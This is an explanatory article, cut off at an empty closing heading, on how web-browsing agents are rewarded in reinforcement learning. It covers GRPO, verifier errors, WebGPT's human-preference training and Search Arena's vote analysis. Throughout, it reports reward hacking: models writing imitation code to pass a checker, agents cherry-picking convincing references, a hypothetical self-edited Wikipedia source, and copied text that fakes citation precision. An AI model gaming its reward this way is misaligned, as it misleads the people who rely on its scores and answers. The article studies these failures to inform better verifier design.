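# Reward signals for web-browsing and shopping agents trained by reinforcement learning

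## How a web agent learns from a reward

A web agent is a language model that searches, clicks and types on web pages and gives answers. A user might ask one to find a waterproof jacket under $80 in a men's medium and put it in the cart. Developers train such agents in two main ways. In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations by people or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model under training is called the policy, a rule for choosing the next action. The algorithm has no information about the purpose of the task except the reward, so the finished agent depends heavily on how the reward is computed.

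### One episode

An episode is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final answer, purchase or stop. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up for training on live websites. The agent starts at a fixed address with an instruction. At each step it receives a screenshot, the page's address and a short text message about the effect of its last action, for instance that a click led to no visible navigation. It writes its reasoning and then one or more of 13 browser actions, such as clicking, typing, scrolling, going back or switching tabs. One of the 13, "done", gives the final answer and ends the episode. The episode also ends if the browser fails or the agent runs out of steps (15 in the first stage of training, 30 in the second). The agent's trajectory is the record of everything it saw and did during the episode. Scoring for success starts only once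 the trajectory is complete.

The reward comes so late because the final result is easier to check than the steps leading to it. An agent can reach the same jacket through the search box, a category menu or a price filter, and a click that looks like a detour may be a sensible comparison of two sellers. Checking the final cart only requires deciding whether it holds a suitable jacket. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes the usual reward as 1 on completion and 0 at every earlier step, over trajectories of 50 to 200 steps. A single reward at the end doesn't show which of the dozens of decisions mattered, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

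Some recent systems score individual steps. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) uses synthetic websites whose hidden records the training software can read. The software gives the agent part of the reward each time it meets a necessary condition, such as reaching a required page or creating the right entry. In *CLIFT* (2026), a language model compares a group of attempts in one call and scores each step of each attempt.

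### Where the score comes from

The verifier is the program or model that decides whether the agent completed the task. Rewards for web agents come from four main sources.

The first reward signal is human preference. WebGPT, OpenAI's question-answering system of 2021, learned from people's choices between pairs of answers with references. Developers usually use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. This method requires paying people to compare answers, and it misses anything they don't stop to check. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, argues that preference tuning is good for shaping taste but poor for improving correctness, because flattery can raise the reward model's score.

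A matching formula compares the agent's output with a stored target. WebShop, a simulated store, computes its reward from the overlap between the product bought and the product requested. Such a formula takes very little compute, but it ignores everything outside the stored fields. Its designer must also decide how to score partly right answers. On tasks with several fields to fill, *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) found that exact matching produced too few positive scores to learn from, and its main training runs gave partial credit for each recovered field. Partial credit helps the agent learn, but it also rewards answers that are only nearly right.

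A checking program inspects the result itself. WebArena, a collection of self-hosted websites, comes with programs that test the agent's answer or the final state of the site. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) similarly uses cloned sites and a script that queries the database after the agent stops, without relying on a model's judgment. Running a check takes little compute, but writing one for every task and hosting the sites takes a lot of work, and the program tests only the conditions its author thought to include. Hosting alone can limit training. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) reports running only four WebArena servers despite extensive engineering, which limited training to four sessions at once.

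The last source of reward is a judge, a language model that reads all or part of the trajectory and returns a verdict. A judge needs no stored answer and no access to the site's database. In OpenWebRL, the default judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which receives the instruction, the final answer, the action history and three recent screenshots. A typical training run makes 43,200 calls to the judge and costs about $545. A judge can consider almost anything in the material it receives, but that material includes the agent's own account of what it did.

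Where an agent trains often determines whether its reward comes from a judge or from rules. In Yang and colleagues' overview of earlier training pipelines, every pipeline that trains on the open web uses a judge, because outsiders cannot query a live shop's database. For agents that learn by acting on websites, rule-based rewards appear in the overview only with simulated or self-hosted sites.

All four sources make two kinds of error. In a false pass, the verifier scores a failed attempt as a success, and in a false fail, it scores a successful attempt as a failure. These errors affect training very differently because of how an algorithm turns scores into changes to the model.

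### From a score to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the policy already sometimes produces, so developers often begin with imitation learning. In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model that completed 6.1% of their test tasks. Imitation learning raised this to 20.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 33.9%. Yang and colleagues needed only 412 demonstrations for their imitation stage. However, a small mistake can take an agent trained by imitation to a page that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another. In the worst case, as Hu and colleagues note, the total error grows with the square of the episode's length.

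The next stage is usually some form of policy-gradient training. The policy attempts a task with some randomness, so that its attempts differ, and the verifier scores each one. For every action in an attempt, the algorithm computes the gradient, which is the direction to adjust the model's weights to make that action more probable in the same situation. The algorithm moves the weights in that direction after a good attempt and in the opposite direction after a bad one. The size of the move depends on how good or bad the attempt was.

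A reward of 1 is stronger evidence of a good attempt on a task that the agent almost never completes than on one it always completes. Training therefore uses an attempt's advantage, which is its reward relative to the expected reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard method, estimates the expected reward with a second network. This network is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory use and computation. PPO also clips each update to limit how much a single batch of attempts can change the policy.

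*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, dropped the second network and introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy attempts the same task several times, and the group supplies its own standard:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If a group of four attempts earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt's advantage is 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or +1.73, and each failed attempt's is −0.25 ÷ 0.43, or −0.58. (*OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact values depend on the convention for the standard deviation. The sample standard deviation is 0.5, which gives advantages of +1.5 and −0.5.) In the web-agent version, every action in an attempt receives the same advantage, so an unnecessary detour in the successful attempt gets +1.73, while a useful search in a failed one gets −0.58.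 These errors should roughly cancel over many groups, because useful actions appear more often in successful attempts.

Now suppose that the 1 was a false pass. All four attempts failed, and a correct verifier would have returned four zeros. A group with identical rewards produces no update, which is why Yang and colleagues discard such groups. Because of one wrong verdict, this group instead produces the strongest update in the batch, and that update reinforces the wrong behaviour.

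A false fail discourages correct work. If one of the three zeros was really a success, the correct rewards were 1, 1, 0 and 0, and both successful attempts should have received +1. Instead, one of them receives −0.58, the same as the real failures. The penalty is larger on an easy task. If three attempts pass and the fourth is a false fail, the fourth receives −1.73.

False passes are a particular problem on hard tasks, whatever the algorithm, because the agent fails far more often than it succeeds. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2% of its attempts, and a verifier passes every success but also 5% of the failures. About seven in ten passes are then false, even though the verifier is right 95% of the time.

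The KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from its starting model in pursuit of reward. It is a deduction from the reward that grows as the two diverge, and it is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *DeepSeekMath* describes the penalty as the standard way to avoid over-optimising a reward model, and in GRPO it applies the penalty directly in the training objective. Yang and colleagues set the penalty to zero, so the policy is trained only on the reward for the episode.

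Best-of-n, also called rejection sampling, does not change the policy's weights. The policy writes n answers, and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This limits the choice to answers the policy would already write, but with a large n the search finds both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. If developers then fine-tune the policy on the answers they kept, best-of-n becomes a training method too.

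### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the task as intended. The agent doesn't have to be trying to cheat. The policy only needs to produce the shortcut once or twice by chance, in a group where the legitimate attempts score lower.

A verifier flaw that is harmless in a one-off test can therefore be serious in training. In a test, the verifier scores a fixed set of attempts by a model it did not help train. If one attempt in a hundred gets a false pass, the only effect is that the measured success rate is about one percentage point too high. In training, that attempt gets a large positive advantage, so the next batch contains more like it, and those are rewarded in turn. The error rate measured before training is soon out of date. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier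 accepts, including false passes. They conclude that an error's initial frequency matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger it.

Random errors in the reward are fairly harmless. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO with a verifier that makes random errors and tested the result on Python programming tasks. The effect depends on the share of correct attempts that pass minus the share of incorrect attempts that pass. While this difference is positive, noise mainly slows learning. At zero the policy drifts, and below zero training makes it worse.

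Systematic errors affect training differently from random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted flaws in an otherwise perfect checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted answers that were close to correct, the policy learned to give close answers. By about step 50 nearly every wrong answer passed, and real accuracy stalled. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "python", one model learned to write imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. Rejecting correct answers did far less harm. A checker that rejected every correct answer in English only delayed learning, and one of the models avoided this by answering in Chinese. The models also did not learn to exploit every false pass. Trigger phrases that were rare at the start and tended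 to accompany wrong answers died out.

These were short problems with deliberately planted flaws, and a shopping site is messier. Gupta and Joshi write that training studies of verification for agents do not yet exist, but one comparison in OpenWebRL comes close. When Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small general-purpose model, the training reward rose higher, but success on a separate set of web tasks was substantially lower. They call this clear reward hacking. Another judge of the same size, which they had trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts, did not produce this mismatch, so size alone cannot explain it. This is a single comparison, but it involves a real web agent and a flaw that nobody introduced on purpose.

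A shortcut that an agent picks up in training is stronger evidence than most, because it proves that a policy can find the shortcut. An exploit that an auditor builds by hand proves that the verifier would accept it, but not that any policy would find it. A bias measured in people's votes or a judge's verdicts indicates only which way training on those votes or verdicts would push a policy.

The difference between testing and training matters more because the two often share a verifier. A benchmark built to compare finished systems is convenient for training because it already has tasks, websites and scoring. Wei and colleagues divided WebArena's tasks into 647 for training and 165 for testing, and used the benchmark's own checks as a reward of 0 or 1. The agent is then trained to pass checks that once had to grade only a few hundred attempts per system. Training runs are large, and the main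 one in OpenWebRL produced about 54,000 trajectories. Since the same kind of check also grades the held-out tasks, a shortcut learned in training can raise the test score along with the reward. Yang and colleagues could tell that their small judge had failed because a different model, GPT-4.1, graded the evaluation.

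## WebGPT: human preferences over answers with references

In 2021 language models usually answered questions from memory, and readers had no easy way to check the answers. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a simple web browser and trained it to answer open-ended questions with quotations from the pages it visited. The quotations were for readers and also for the people who scored the answers for training. The team expected these people to score more reliably if they had passages to check the claims against.

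Most of the questions in WebGPT came from ELI5, a dataset from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where users ask for plain explanations. A good answer is a paragraph long and can take many forms, so a program cannot score it by comparing it with a stored answer. WebGPT used human preferences instead.

### A browser made of text

GPT-3 could only read and write text, so the browser presented everything as text. At each step the model received a summary containing the question, its past actions and the part of the current page at its cursor. This summary was its only record of earlier steps. It replied with one command, which could search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase in the page, scroll, go back or quote a passage. Two other commands ended the browsing, one to start writing the answer and one to skip a nonsensical or controversial question.

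The model collected references with a quote command. It typed out a passage, and the software stored the passage with the page's title and domain only if it appeared in the current page, so the model could not invent a quotation. Browsing ended when the model chose to stop or reached a limit on its actions or on the total length of its references. The model then received the question and its stored quotes, without the surrounding pages, and wrote its answer. The browser hid Reddit, Quora and any page that overlapped closely with the question or a reference answer.

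Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 cannot reliably produce commands in the right format, so the team began with imitation. People used a graphical version of the browser to answer about 6,000 questions, spending around 15 minutes on each. Models trained on these demonstrations then produced pairs of answers to the same question, and people compared about 21,500 pairs. Each comparison took around 10 minutes, or about 3,600 hours in total. The team hired 56 contractors, most of them with at least an undergraduate degree, but five people supplied about half of the data, so the "human preferences" in WebGPT are largely the preferences of those five, working under OpenAI's instructions.

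### How people compared two answers

A labeller first read the question and could flag it as senseless or unfit to answer, which ended the task. Otherwise, they read the first answer with its references and rated the trustworthiness of any source the answer relied on. They then marked how well supported and how relevant each claim in the answer was. After doing the same for the second answer, they compared the two on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of the information at each level of support, and on coherence. Finally, they judged which answer was more useful overall, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

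A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. Nakano and colleagues did not require labellers to research whether a claim was true, because they considered this difficult and subjective. For the overall verdict, they suggested a rough order of priority: unsupported information, then whether the answer dealt with the core question, then extra helpful information, coherence and citation errors, and irrelevant material.

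Training used only the overall verdict from each comparison, and treated "much better" and "better" as the same. If a labeller marked two claims in an answer as unsupported but still preferred that answer, the reward model would learn only that it was preferred. For most of the project, labellers had to complete every part in only 10% of comparisons, and could skip everything except the overall verdict in the rest. The team also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other annotations, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

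Labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. The team counted half an agreement when one person chose an answer and the other called a tie. Two people picking A or B at random would agree 50% of the time, so the labellers' judgments were informative but very noisy.

### From comparisons to a reward

The reward model began as a copy of the imitation-trained model, modified to output a single number. Its input was the question, the stored quotes and the answer. Its output, *r*, works like an Elo rating in chess, where only the difference between two players' ratings matters. The difference between two answers' scores gives the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B:

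P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equivalently, the difference is the logit (the natural logarithm of the odds) of that probability. Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of 1 for A predicts that it wins 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 predicts 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which penalises it for giving a low probability to the labeller's actual choice. With *p* for the predicted probability that A wins, the loss on one comparison is

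loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where *y* is 1 if the labeller preferred A, 0 if the labeller preferred B, and 0.5 for a tie. Suppose the model scores A one point above B. If the labeller agrees, the loss is 0.31, and if the labeller prefers B, it is 1.31. If the labeller calls a tie, the loss is 0.81, and the model could have reduced it to 0.69 by giving both answers the same score. A tie therefore pulls two scores together. Nakano and colleagues trained the final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation.

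They used the reward model in two ways. The first was best-of-n, with 4, 16 or 64 attempts per question and fresh browsing for every attempt. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO. There the reward for an episode was the final score minus a KL penalty, which the software charged at every token (a word or piece of a word). In its standard form this is

reward = r(question, quotes, answer) − β × Σ ln(π(token) ÷ π₀(token))

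where the sum runs over the tokens the model wrote, π is the probability that the current policy gives to a token, and π₀ is the probability that the imitation model gives to it. The team set β to 0.02. Their largest model ended reinforcement learning with a total divergence of about 12 nats per episode, a nat being the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. The penalty at that point comes to only about a quarter of a point of reward. To limit the drift they relied partly on stopping early, at a point they chose by having people evaluate the answers.

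Browsing earned reward only through the score of the finished answer. Writing the answer affected that score slightly more than browsing did, although it took far fewer steps. The team therefore had the model write 15 extra answers from each set of quotes, which roughly halved the number of browsing episodes needed for training.

### What people thought of the answers

The strongest system was the 175-billion-parameter model with best-of-64. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, with ties counting as half. A model that only imitates demonstrators should not be expected to pass 50%, so Nakano and colleagues took this as evidence that the preference data had improved the answers. But if a well-chosen reference could mislead the labellers who supplied the training data, it could also mislead the labellers in this test, who followed the same procedure.

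A second test removed the references. New contractors, with much shorter instructions, compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answers and preferred WebGPT's 69% of the time. The instructions told them to check claims that were not obvious with a search engine, so this result doesn't depend on persuasive quotations. However, WebGPT's style differed from Reddit's, which made the comparison less blind, and many ELI5 questions had received only a few low-effort replies. The authors considered the comparison with their demonstrators more meaningful.

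The team also used TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 and worse than people. The two figures differ because an evasive reply such as "I have no comment" counts as true but not as informative. WebGPT rarely evaded, but it sometimes quoted very unreliable sources. For example, it answered a question about dreams and wishes by saying that people can make a wish come true "by the power of thought". Requiring references did not prevent this, because a quotation can be genuine even when its source is unreliable.

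### Why best-of-64 beat reinforcement learning

Best-of-64 sampling and reinforcement learning both optimized the same reward model's score, but best-of-64 worked better. People preferred its answers to the plain imitation model's 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. On the logit scale, these advantages are about 0.75 and 0.32. Applying best-of-64 to the model trained by reinforcement learning gave little improvement over best-of-64 alone.

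Nakano and colleagues offered several possible reasons why best-of-64 outperformed reinforcement learning. Best-of-64 uses far more computation per question. It also lets the system visit many more websites and judge the findings with hindsight, which helps when search results are unpredictable. Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning needs careful tuning. Most of the answers in the comparison data came from imitation models and best-of-n, so the reward model was trained on few answers like those reinforcement learning produces. This may have made it easier to overoptimise, meaning that its score kept rising after the real quality of the answers had stopped improving. Combining the two methods may have disappointed because both exploit the same errors in the same reward model, and because reinforcement learning makes a policy's attempts more alike, which leaves best-of-64 less to choose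 from.

No experiment in the paper separates these explanations, but one result indirectly suggests overoptimisation. The team trained a second reward model on separate data to estimate human preferences cheaply, and reported that it predicted them well as long as reinforcement learning had not been used.

Two of the authors studied the problem more systematically the next year. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a large "gold" reward model, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. This allowed them to measure the true objective, by definition the gold score, as often as they liked. It rose at first and then fell while the smaller model's score was still climbing. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score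 closely followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)  reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, β being unrelated to the penalty coefficient above. For best-of-n the curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α ÷ 2β. Larger reward models and more comparison data made the decline less severe. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

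WebGPT's two methods, best-of-n and reinforcement learning, can be roughly compared by their divergence from the starting policy. The usual formula for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.2 nats for n = 64. The divergence for reinforcement learning is about 12 nats, so it seems to have moved the policy almost four times as far for less than half of the gain. Best-of-n would need about 440,000 attempts per question to reach 12 nats.

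The comparison proves less than it appears to, mainly because divergence does not measure how hard a method has pushed on the reward. A policy can increase its divergence by changing its wording in ways that have no effect on the score. Best-of-n also stays close to the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the one before, and Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the two methods. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI post that discusses WebGPT, likewise cautions that "not all nats are equal". A less serious problem is that the 3.2 nats are only a ceiling. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence, so correcting the figure can only widen the gap.

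When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the smaller model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. So the 12 nats are not evidence that WebGPT's reinforcement learning had overoptimised. The extra browsing and the tuning may explain why best-of-64 beat it as much as the reward model does.

### The incentive to cherry-pick

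Nakano and colleagues worried most that their procedure "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", whether or not those references fairly represent the evidence. This flaw would remain even if the reward model predicted every labeller perfectly.

The incentive arises because the labeller and the reward model were given the answer and its quotes, but not the other pages the agent opened. Suppose someone asks whether a supplement improves sleep. In one episode the agent opens five pages, four of which report no effect, and quotes only the fifth. In another it opens only that fifth page. If the quote and the answer are the same, the reward model gives both episodes the same score. A third answer that quotes both sides is fairer, but it may look less decisive and less useful, and so get a lower score. Reinforcement learning would then push the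 policy away from such answers, even though no one asked for one-sided ones.

The labellers' 73% agreement rate does not measure this problem. Labellers disagree partly because of random error, and Rad and colleagues found that random error in verifiers mainly slows learning. But the labellers were all missing the same pages, so they could all approve a one-sided answer, and better training or closer checks on their work would not necessarily reveal the bias.

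It is unclear how far WebGPT learned to do this. Nakano and colleagues saw an early sign in its habit of accepting the assumptions built into questions, so they tested it on 60 questions about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Each topic had a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming version. For the moon landing, these were "Could the moon landing really be fake?", "When did the moon landing happen?" and "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" The affirming versions tended to draw inaccurate answers more often at all three model sizes. But the models refuted the false beliefs more often than they affirmed them, and the largest model did so most. The team found no clear evidence that the wording of the question changed this, though they considered the sample too small for definite conclusions.

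The test would not have settled the matter even with 6,000 questions. It measured errors in the answers, and a cherry-picked answer can be accurate in every sentence. It also did not compare the models before and after preference training, so it could not have traced a bias to the reward. In a smaller probe, the team used the reward model to score 64 of the imitation model's answers to "What does a wedding look like?" Most assumed a Western wedding. Only eight noted that there is no standard wedding, and two of those eight were talking about American weddings. One of these two got the highest score of all 64, so on this one question the reward model favoured an answer that still assumed a Western wedding.

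Nakano and colleagues also imagined that an agent able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a convincing source, then quote its own edit. If the agent happened to do this once and the answer scored well, reinforcement learning would probably reinforce the behavior, even if no demonstrator had shown it how. WebGPT could not do this because it could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links, and the team judged the risk very low. Neither an agent nor an auditor had carried out such an edit. Many later systems lack that restriction, however. For example, the agents that Yang and colleagues trained on live websites can type into pages.

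The team nevertheless has a strong case for references over bare answers. It argues that labellers can decide whether a passage supports a claim much more easily than whether a technical or vague claim is true. Researchers can also write down a clear procedure for judging support, which should make labellers more consistent, and readers can check the sources afterwards. However, the paper gives no agreement rate for answers without references to compare with the 73%. References make it harder to get an invented fact past a labeller, but they protect much less against a selective answer, because the agent being assessed also chooses the evidence. OpenAI accepted in its announcement of WebGPT that citations would eventually not be enough, since a sufficiently capable model would pick sources that people find convincing, and said there were already signs of this.

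### Debate as a remedy

Nakano and colleagues proposed debate as the remedy, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei had put forward in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In WebGPT's case, one model would look for evidence for a claim and another for evidence against it. If the first quoted the one favourable page about the supplement, the second would gain by quoting the other four.

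Later experiments give this some support. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews studies in which the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. Debate helped in those studies, partly because the debaters revealed the relevant evidence, and it helped less when the judge could read the passage too. A WebGPT labeller is in the same position as a judge who cannot read the passage, the situation in which debate has helped most.

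Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates about scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, in experiments with a total of 507 participants. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left them wrong about two times in five. In a comparison condition, a single model argued for one answer and the judge could question it. Accuracy there fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. That condition is closer to WebGPT, where one agent presents the case for its own answer.

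Replacing the people with models is riskier. In one setting, Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant. They did not train any debaters, and the training studies they review report mixed results. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found less reward hacking with debate than with an ordinary AI-feedback baseline, but Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

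### What replaced the design

Developers of search agents mostly replaced human comparisons of finished answers with automated scoring, rather than with debate. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes how a much more capable successor to WebGPT was trained to browse for a long time and write full reports. Each training task came with either a known answer or a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response, and a reasoning model used it to grade the agent's attempts.

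Rewarding an agent for matching a known answer suits short factual questions. This removes the labeller, whom a one-sided reference could persuade, but it also leaves the agent with no incentive to give good references. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) groups WebGPT with later agents that learn from matching answers and notes that all of them are rewarded for the quality of the final answer. None has a separate training signal for faithfulness, meaning whether the answer follows from the evidence the agent retrieved.

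For long answers, rubrics have replaced much of the work that WebGPT's labellers did. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train an eight-billion-parameter research agent. A judge model gives each criterion a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the reward is the weighted sum of the marks divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose an answer fully meets a criterion of weight 2, half meets one of weight 1, and shows a fault with weight −1. It scores (2 + 0.5 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.5. WebGPT's labellers could record similar detail, but their reward model learned only from which answer they preferred.

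The rubrics in *DR Tulu* also change during training. A second model reads several attempts at the same question, including what each found on the web, and writes new criteria that separate good attempts from bad ones. This partly solves WebGPT's problem, because evidence that one attempt left out may appear in another and become a criterion. The system also adds a reward for citations, which an agent can exploit by copying retrieved text word for word to make its citations look precise. Shao and colleagues give this copying as an example of behaviour that a negative criterion can identify and suppress.

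Other systems combine several signals with fixed weights. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) bases half of the reward on the rubric, a fifth on format, a fifth on citation quality, and a tenth on sufficient use of search. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds citation-aware rubrics to a reward for the correct final answer.

Human preferences are still used, but less directly. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts compare pairs of research reports on more than 5,000 questions, with at least three experts for each pair. They used the results to train a model that writes rubrics, rewarding it when its rubric ranked the experts' preferred report higher. A judge model then used the rubrics to score the agent's reports. The experts still compare whole reports, but the agent's score is based on explicit criteria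 that a developer can read.

None of these changes guarantees a fair selection of evidence. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which had passed a check of the final answer. In 33.2% of them, the cited sources did not provide independent support, typically because several pages traced back to the same origin. Another 12.5% ignored a conflict among the sources. No labeller's preference had selected these answers, so an incentive to impress human readers cannot fully explain one-sided evidence, which a reward that ignores the evidence also allows.

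Zhao and colleagues then built a reward model that takes as input the question, the answer, its citations and the pool of documents the agent retrieved. These inputs supply much of what WebGPT's reward model lacked. The model applies a series of checks in order and scores each answer by how far it gets. The early checks concern citations and independent sources, and the fourth tests whether the answer overlooks a conflict. After training on this reward, the agent got 40.2% of its answers past the fourth check, up from 19.1%, as judged by a separate model.

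Most of that gain came from the earlier checks. Before training, 39% of the answers that reached the fourth check failed it by overlooking a conflict, and after training 35% did. The agent had become much better at citing independent sources but only slightly better at acknowledging sources that disagreed. The experiment fixed the retrieved documents in advance, so it could not test whether an agent would learn to avoid finding conflicting documents.

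## Search Arena: votes for citations that do not support the claim

WebGPT's labellers had detailed instructions to check whether a reliable reference backed each claim, but ordinary users of a search assistant have no such instructions. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected votes from such users and measured which features of an answer correlated with winning. Answers with more citations tended to win, and citations unrelated to their claims correlated with winning almost as strongly as citations that supported them.

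Search Arena ran as a tab on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous language models. A visitor could type any request, see answers from two models with web search side by side, and vote for one or call a tie. In seven weeks from 18 March 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models, from 11,650 people in 136 countries. Only 19.3% of the requests were for a specific fact. The rest were for things like recommendations, analyses or practical help, and like most of WebGPT's questions, they had no stored answer to compare a response with. Miroyan and colleagues point out that the voter wrote the request and is the only person who knows what they wanted, but voters did not have to open any links before voting.

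### Adding citations to the regression

The team analysed the votes with the Bradley-Terry model, the formula that WebGPT's reward model used to turn a difference in scores into a probability. WebGPT worked out a score from the text of each answer, while here each language model has one fixed strength, β. To study a feature such as length, the analyst adds a term for it:

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …))

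Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature. Each γ is a coefficient that measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning, after controlling for which models wrote the answers. The regression fits the coefficients and the models' strengths together.

Interpreting a coefficient requires knowing the scale of its feature. Miroyan and colleagues use "normalized differences", following a method from *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena. For citations, the method divides the difference between the two answers' counts by the sum of those counts. Six citations against two gives (6 − 2) ÷ 8, or 0.5, and so does thirty against ten. A further normalisation, presumably division by the standard deviation, then makes the features comparable. One unit is therefore roughly a typical gap between two answers, not one extra citation.

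The table converts each feature's coefficient into the chance that answer A wins when it is one unit higher than answer B on that feature and the two are otherwise equal.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| Citations that support their claim | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claim | 0.273 | 56.8% |

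None of these effects is large. Even when one answer leads by one unit in length, the other still wins about 42 times in 100. Strikingly, the effects of supporting and irrelevant citations differ by only 0.3 percentage points. The number of citations that contradicted their claim had no significant effect. This doesn't prove that voters are indifferent to contradictions, because a sample with too few of them would also produce no significant result.

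The association between citations and votes also varied with the type of request. It was strongest for analyses and not significant for practical guidance such as debugging, perhaps because people can test such advice by trying it. With the number of citations held constant, answers that linked to technical sites, community blogs or social media were more likely to win, while answers that linked to Wikipedia were more likely to lose (−0.071). In the losing answers, the team found Wikipedia articles that were too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events.

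### How far to trust the result

The figures for supporting and irrelevant citations come from a much smaller sample than the rest because they required reading the cited pages. Miroyan and colleagues took about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request and downloaded more than 20,000 web documents for the roughly 780 conversations that remained. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into pairs of a claim and a cited web address, compared each claim with the page, and labelled the pair "support", "irrelevant" or "contradict". Human experts checked a subset of its output.

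With so few conversations, the two coefficients are less precise than their three decimal places suggest. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is roughly ±0.14, more than ten times the gap between the coefficients. Voters may therefore have a modest preference for citations that support the claim, which this sample is too small to show. Labelling errors would also hide such a preference, because if Gemini sometimes confused supporting and irrelevant citations, each count would include some of the other kind and the coefficients would move closer together.

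Some of the irrelevant citations linked to pages on a related subject, and some claims went slightly beyond what the cited page said. A voter would have to open the link and read closely to notice. Missing these errors is therefore more understandable, but the votes are still no better as a reward.

Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis "purely correlational", and the pattern has other possible explanations. Longer answers contain more claims and so more citations of every kind, and the team describes adding only the three citation counts to this regression, without mentioning length. A model that searches more widely may also find better material while picking up more stray links. In either case, irrelevant citations would correlate with winning even if they persuaded nobody. An experiment could settle whether they influence votes by showing different voters the same answer with good,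 irrelevant or no citations. The team took the possibility of a direct effect seriously enough to switch off a search model's inline citations when entering it in the ordinary chat arena, to avoid biasing the vote.

Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the user 68% of the time. This makes the votes roughly as noisy as those of WebGPT's trained labellers. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because an expert cannot know preferences the user did not state.

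### What a reward model would learn from the votes

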